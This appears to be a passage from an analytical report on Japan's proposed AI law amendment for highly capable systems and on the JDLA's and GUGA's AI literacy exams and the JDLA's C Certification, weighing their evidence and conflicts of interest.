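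In October the government set up a working group to review the law, because of growing concern that people could misuse powerful AI or that it could behave unexpectedly and endanger lives. The group's seven members again include Atsushi and Yosuke Okada but not Ryutaro. At the first meeting, an unnamed member said that Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law.

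Officials presented a draft on 11 November. According to 日本時事新聞, they divided AI systems into those above a certain level of capability and the rest, and risks into certain specified ones and the rest. They saw a strong need for hard law only where a highly capable system poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other combinations.

Companies providing such systems would have to take safety measures and report to the state. If a company did too little, the state could first recommend changes and then order them, with penalties for disobeying. A more detailed outline a week later covered AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and it included foreign companies, 日本時事新聞 reported. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or ignored an order. By 29 November the government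 had settled on the main points of the amendment, including mandatory reports of serious incidents, according to the news agency Kyodo.

The amendment would be a clear break with the 2025 Act, but it is consistent with some of what the companies said in 2024. Furukawa's approach would still apply to most uses of AI, and a small startup below the threshold wouldn't have to file the new reports. The companies' claim that rules on particular uses were enough has held up badly. Officials now argue that the laws governing individual industries don't adequately cover the companies that provide the most capable AI.

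Preferred Networks' doubts about foreign developers are still relevant. Members of the working group worried that a law Japan couldn't enforce abroad would mostly burden Japanese companies. The group also has to decide which systems count as highly capable. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, while California and some other American states use 10²⁶. One objection in the working group was that developers will need less computing power over time, so a fixed threshold could miss dangerous models. Measuring what a model can do would address this, but somebody has to design and run the tests.

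Most companies that use AI for office work would see little change, since guidelines would still apply to them. An expert group has also been revising the risk section of those guidelines, the AI Guidelines for Business, since August 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The group had met three times by late October, and officials had not published their briefing papers for any of the meetings.

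## How do the association's exams and certificates serve its policy?

A guideline is of little use to an employee who doesn't understand it. The JDLA's exams test whether people know enough about AI to use it sensibly. Since 2026, its C Certification has done something similar for organisations.

### Okada's case for AI literacy

Okada argued for AI literacy at a forum in Ehime on 18 July 2024. Several of his slides on literacy credit no outside source, so they are a better guide to his own views than the borrowed slides on national strategy. In them, he argued that AI was turning from a matter for companies into a matter for each individual, and that everyone in business would need a common grounding in it. Two of these slides contain only the claim that not using AI is the risk.

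Okada also thought it very important that everyone in an organisation learn, not just one person. Staff would also need rules and somewhere to practise, and he saw a positive mood across the organisation as the key. This is mainly an argument about adoption. Elsewhere in the lecture he covered the risks of using AI, but here he stressed the danger of being left behind.

The lecture also included the JDLA's promotional slides for the G Test, its exam in AI knowledge for people who use AI in business. In the slides, the association blames most failed attempts to go digital on a lack of literacy across the company. It supports this with a scoring table from the company Digital Growth Academia. An organisation loses a point for each person who knows nothing about digital technology, gets zero for each person who understands it but doesn't use it, and gains a point for each person who can use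 digital tools. It then multiplies the number of people who can find uses for the technology by the number who can build it, and adds the result to its score.

If 90 of an organisation's 100 people know nothing, five can find uses and five can build, its score is −90 + (5 × 5) = −65. If the 90 learn the basics, the score rises to +25. The table reflects the sensible idea that engineers achieve little where nobody can think of a use for their work. But its weights are assumptions, and they don't really show that everyone must learn. If the organisation instead trained just ten of the 90, five to find uses and five to build, it would score −80 + (10 × 10) = +20, almost as much as if it taught all 90 the basics.

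In the same slides, the JDLA recommends three steps for generative AI. A company first writes its own rules using the association's free template, which had 50,000 downloads in its first month. It then uses the G Test, a paid exam, to teach staff how AI works and what to watch out for. Finally, staff try the tools and swap tips, for example in the JDLA's community for people who have passed its exams.

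### The three exams

Anyone can take the G Test. In 2024 it had about 200 multiple-choice questions in 120 minutes, which candidates answered online at home. According to TAC's *更新版 G検定の試験概要* (2026), a notice from a publisher of exam textbooks, the online version now has about 145 questions in 100 minutes, which allows 41 seconds per question instead of 36. The JDLA is holding six online sittings in 2026, plus three at test centres, where candidates get 120 minutes. The fee is still 13,200 yen, or 5,500 yen for students.

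The 2024 syllabus had seven headings. Six covered what AI is, its history and problems, and how machine learning and deep learning work. The seventh, on using deep learning in society, covered law and ethics along with project planning and data preparation. The legal part covered privacy, copyright, patents, unfair competition and contracts, and the ethical part included bias, transparency, accountability and deepfakes. Law, ethics and risk therefore made up part of one heading, but headings are a poor guide to how many questions each subject gets.

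The E Qualification is for engineers who build deep learning systems. Candidates answer about 100 multiple-choice questions in 120 minutes at a test centre, in February or August. In 2024 the fee was 33,000 yen, with discounts for students and JDLA members. Candidates must also have completed a JDLA-accredited course in the previous two years. The JDLA (2018) explained this rule by saying that a short exam alone could hardly measure an engineer's ability, partly because deep learning models take a long time to train.

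The E Qualification's questions can be quite technical. In a sample from the JDLA (2018), candidates choose the line of code that correctly adjusts a network's weights during training. The 2024 syllabus covered mathematics, machine learning, deep learning and computing environments. It had no heading for law or ethics, and the nearest topic was how to explain a model's results. This gap is odd because engineers often choose the training data. Engineers can also take the G Test, but the E Qualification doesn't require it. A new syllabus applied to the August 2026 exam, according to a JF Solutions advertisement for practice books, *Post-Certification Program Training* (2026).

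The Generative AI Test is a short online test, held in June and December as of 2024. The JDLA uses it to check whether someone knows enough to use tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney safely and effectively at work. Of the three exams, this one is closest in purpose to the template.

By July 2024, 121,123 people had taken the G Test and 80,087 had passed, by the JDLA's count. For the E Qualification, 10,915 had taken the exam and 7,885 had passed. About two thirds of G Test candidates passed, compared with 57% of the 1,448 who sat the first exam in December 2017, according to the JDLA (2018).

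About 26,100 people took the G Test in 2020, 20,700 in 2022 and 23,400 in 2023. The number rose by only 13% in ChatGPT's first full year and stayed below its 2020 peak. More than 70% of those who had passed by July 2024 did so in 2022 or earlier, nearly all of them before ChatGPT came out. Their certificates show that they understood deep learning, but are little evidence that they know how to prompt a chatbot. The JDLA addresses this through its community for people who have passed, which holds study sessions and hackathons to help members keep their knowledge up to date.

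### GUGA's rival exam

The Generative AI Utilization Promotion Association (GUGA) is a separate body that also runs an exam. It dates from 10 May 2023, nine days after the JDLA published its template. Okada is not among the directors, auditor or advisers in GUGA's organisation chart of April 2025 (GUGA, 2025), but the document doesn't name everyone on GUGA's council of more than 50 AI experts. GUGA's chairman is Satoshi Ihata, who founded Japan's association of financial planners. The two bodies have some people in common, such as the lawyer Masahiro Samejima, a GUGA director who was an expert member of the JDLA in 2018.

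Ihata's reasoning is close to Matsuo's. He concluded from his experience with financial planners that a skill spreads through society when a qualification sets a standard for it (GUGA, 2024).

GUGA's Generative AI Passport exam is for beginners. It has 60 multiple-choice questions to answer in 60 minutes, and cost 11,000 yen in 2025. One of its five chapters covers security, privacy, infringement of other people's rights and principles for AI in society. The others cover AI, generative AI, recent trends and writing prompts. GUGA compares AI literacy to a driving licence, and thinks the riskiest employee is one who uses the tools well but doesn't know the dangers. In his slides, Okada puts more weight on the danger of not using AI at all.

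GUGA and the JDLA both train people and make policy proposals. GUGA concentrates on generative AI and also sells tailored training and an identity card that shows what its holder has studied. The JDLA covers deep learning more broadly, tests engineers and certifies organisations.

The total number of people who had taken GUGA's exam grew from 16,132 by February 2025 to more than 110,000 by June 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *GUGAの「生成AIパスポート試験」、2026年6月試験で累計受験者数が11万名を突破* (2026). GUGA then reported over 130,000 takers for 2026 alone, more than the G Test drew in its first six and a half years. Many employers and workers apparently want an AI certificate with a shorter, more basic exam than the G Test.

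### The C Certification

The C Certification could give companies that follow the government's guidelines the kind of reward one speaker suggested in 2024. Companies, local governments and other corporate bodies can apply, according to *経営共創基盤、「C認証（AI Governance Core Certification）」を取得* (2026), the consultancy IGPI's 4 August announcement that it had obtained the certificate.

The "C" stands for "core". Matsuo listed four criteria in his Nikkei Business interview, which the JDLA sponsored:

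- The organisation knows which AI it uses.
- It has a body responsible for dealing with risk.
- It assesses the risks.
- It responds to them.

Suppose a sales team has connected a chatbot to the customer database without telling anyone. Matsuo gave this sort of hidden connection as an example of what companies should watch for. Under the first criterion, the company would have to find out about the chatbot, since it can't assess or act on a connection it doesn't know about. The responsible body would then consider, for instance, whether the provider could train its model on customers' details. It might respond by moving the team to an approved tool or cutting off access to the database.

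An applicant starts with a JDLA-registered consultancy, which checks the organisation's current arrangements and helps improve them. The organisation then applies to the JDLA, which assesses it and awards the certificate. Matsuo gave no price, but an applicant can expect to pay for the consultancy's work as well as any assessment fee.

The main alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also requires internal audits and management reviews, which Matsuo said the C Certification leaves out. These take a lot of work, but they help to show whether the organisation still follows its rules a year after the consultants have left.

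Matsuo hopes that companies of every size will adopt the lighter scheme, since large ones are ahead in building AI governance. But small companies can also meet the international standard. Godot, a startup founded in 2022, obtained Japan's first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in April 2025, according to 鈴井's *AIMSを通じたAIガバナンスの「実装」* (2026). The C Certification can cover more than an ISO certificate, because it applies to a whole legal entity. The ISO certificate that NTT Data obtained in November 2025 was for a single generative AI product, according to 伏田's *生成AIソリューション「LITRON® Generative Assistant」の開発および提供* (2026).

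The bigger difference may be in who checks the assessor. According to ISMS-AC (2026), which accredits information security certifiers, a certification body certifies a Japanese company's information security, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. AI management is moving the same way. In August 2026 Japan adopted an international standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems (日本規格協会, *JIS Q 42006*, 2026).

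The JDLA had known about the planned standard for years. *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅲ期）第6回 開催報告* (2023) reports that a speaker at the association's study group on AI governance listed it among developments to watch. Yet for the C Certification, the JDLA writes the criteria, registers the consultancies and assesses the applicants itself. Matsuo mentioned no outside body that checks its work. The JDLA is a third party in that it is separate from the applicant, but it isn't independent of the scheme.

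### Do exams and certificates change conduct?

The JDLA's evidence is mostly about careers and reputation. It told the minister in 2018 that when many employees took the G Test, the level of conversation in the company rose. The promotional slides in Okada's lecture include stories of people who passed and then got a pay rise, changed careers or launched a new service. In a survey of candidates in 2022 and 2023, the association counted more than 350 companies that encouraged staff to take the exam; 295 of them helped with the fee and 132 offered a reward.

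This suggests that employers value the exam, but not that people who pass it behave differently. Someone who volunteers for an AI exam is probably already keener on AI than their colleagues, so studying for it may have little to do with their later success. A better evaluation would compare similar departments, only some of which had trained for the exam, and count how often staff put confidential data into an unapproved tool or passed on a false answer without checking it.

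It is still reasonable to expect the exams to have some effect. Employees who don't know that a chatbot can invent a court case have little reason to check the cases it cites, and an exam can teach them that. But it can't make them check when they are in a hurry, or teach them their own company's rules, such as which tools it has approved, which are often what they most need to know.

In a JDLA survey of 165 G Test candidates in March 2024, those who passed had typically studied for 30 to 50 hours. For 100 employees, that comes to 3,000 to 5,000 hours. If they study during working hours, the company will probably pay far more in wages than the 1.32 million yen in exam fees. A short session on the company's own rules might do more to prevent leaks, although it wouldn't teach employees how deep learning works.

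Matsuo described one benefit of the C Certification that applies after an accident. A certified company can tell its customers that it knew which AI it was using, had proper management in place and can explain why the accident happened anyway. This is useful to the company, and perhaps to customers who want an explanation, but it does not itself reduce accidents. The association's own map of AI governance, *The AI Governance Ecosystem* (2021), sensibly lists certification alongside audits, insurance and accident investigation, which can deal with some of what a certificate misses.

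### The JDLA's financial interest

The JDLA has a financial interest in recommending its exams. At list prices, the roughly 23,400 people who took the G Test in 2023 would have paid a total of about 130 million yen if all were students, or about 310 million yen if none were. The E Qualification would have added roughly 50 to 70 million yen. These are rough estimates of income before costs, but they are large enough to matter to the association.

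Other organisations also earn money from the exams. Engineers pay separately for the course they need before taking the E Qualification, and the labour ministry may cover up to 70% of the cost. Ehime University is running a 60,000-yen G Test course in December 2026 that qualifies for a regional subsidy. So some public money now helps people prepare for the exams, which is roughly what the JDLA asked for in 2018.

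The C Certification creates a sharper conflict of interest. Only JDLA members can be registered consultancies, so the association decides whether to approve work that its own members have done for paying clients. If it rejects many applicants, fewer companies will hire those members. This is close to the "audit laundering" that Hirano warned the AI System Study Group about, although nothing suggests that the JDLA has passed an organisation that should have failed.

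Matsuo's answer, as far as he gave one, is that a company's own description of its governance isn't enough and somebody needs to confirm it objectively. He said the registered consultancies have the knowledge and experience to help. That explains why an applicant might want expert help, but not why the experts must belong to the association that issues the certificate. He didn't discuss this conflict, and because the interview was sponsored, the interviewer was unlikely to press him on it.

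Okada could still be right that all of a company's staff should understand AI, and the JDLA gives away its template and its talk on ChatGPT when it could have charged for them. But a company can agree with him without agreeing that all its staff should take the G Test. The JDLA could reduce the conflict over the C Certification by opening the consultancy work to non-members and publishing how many applicants it turns down.
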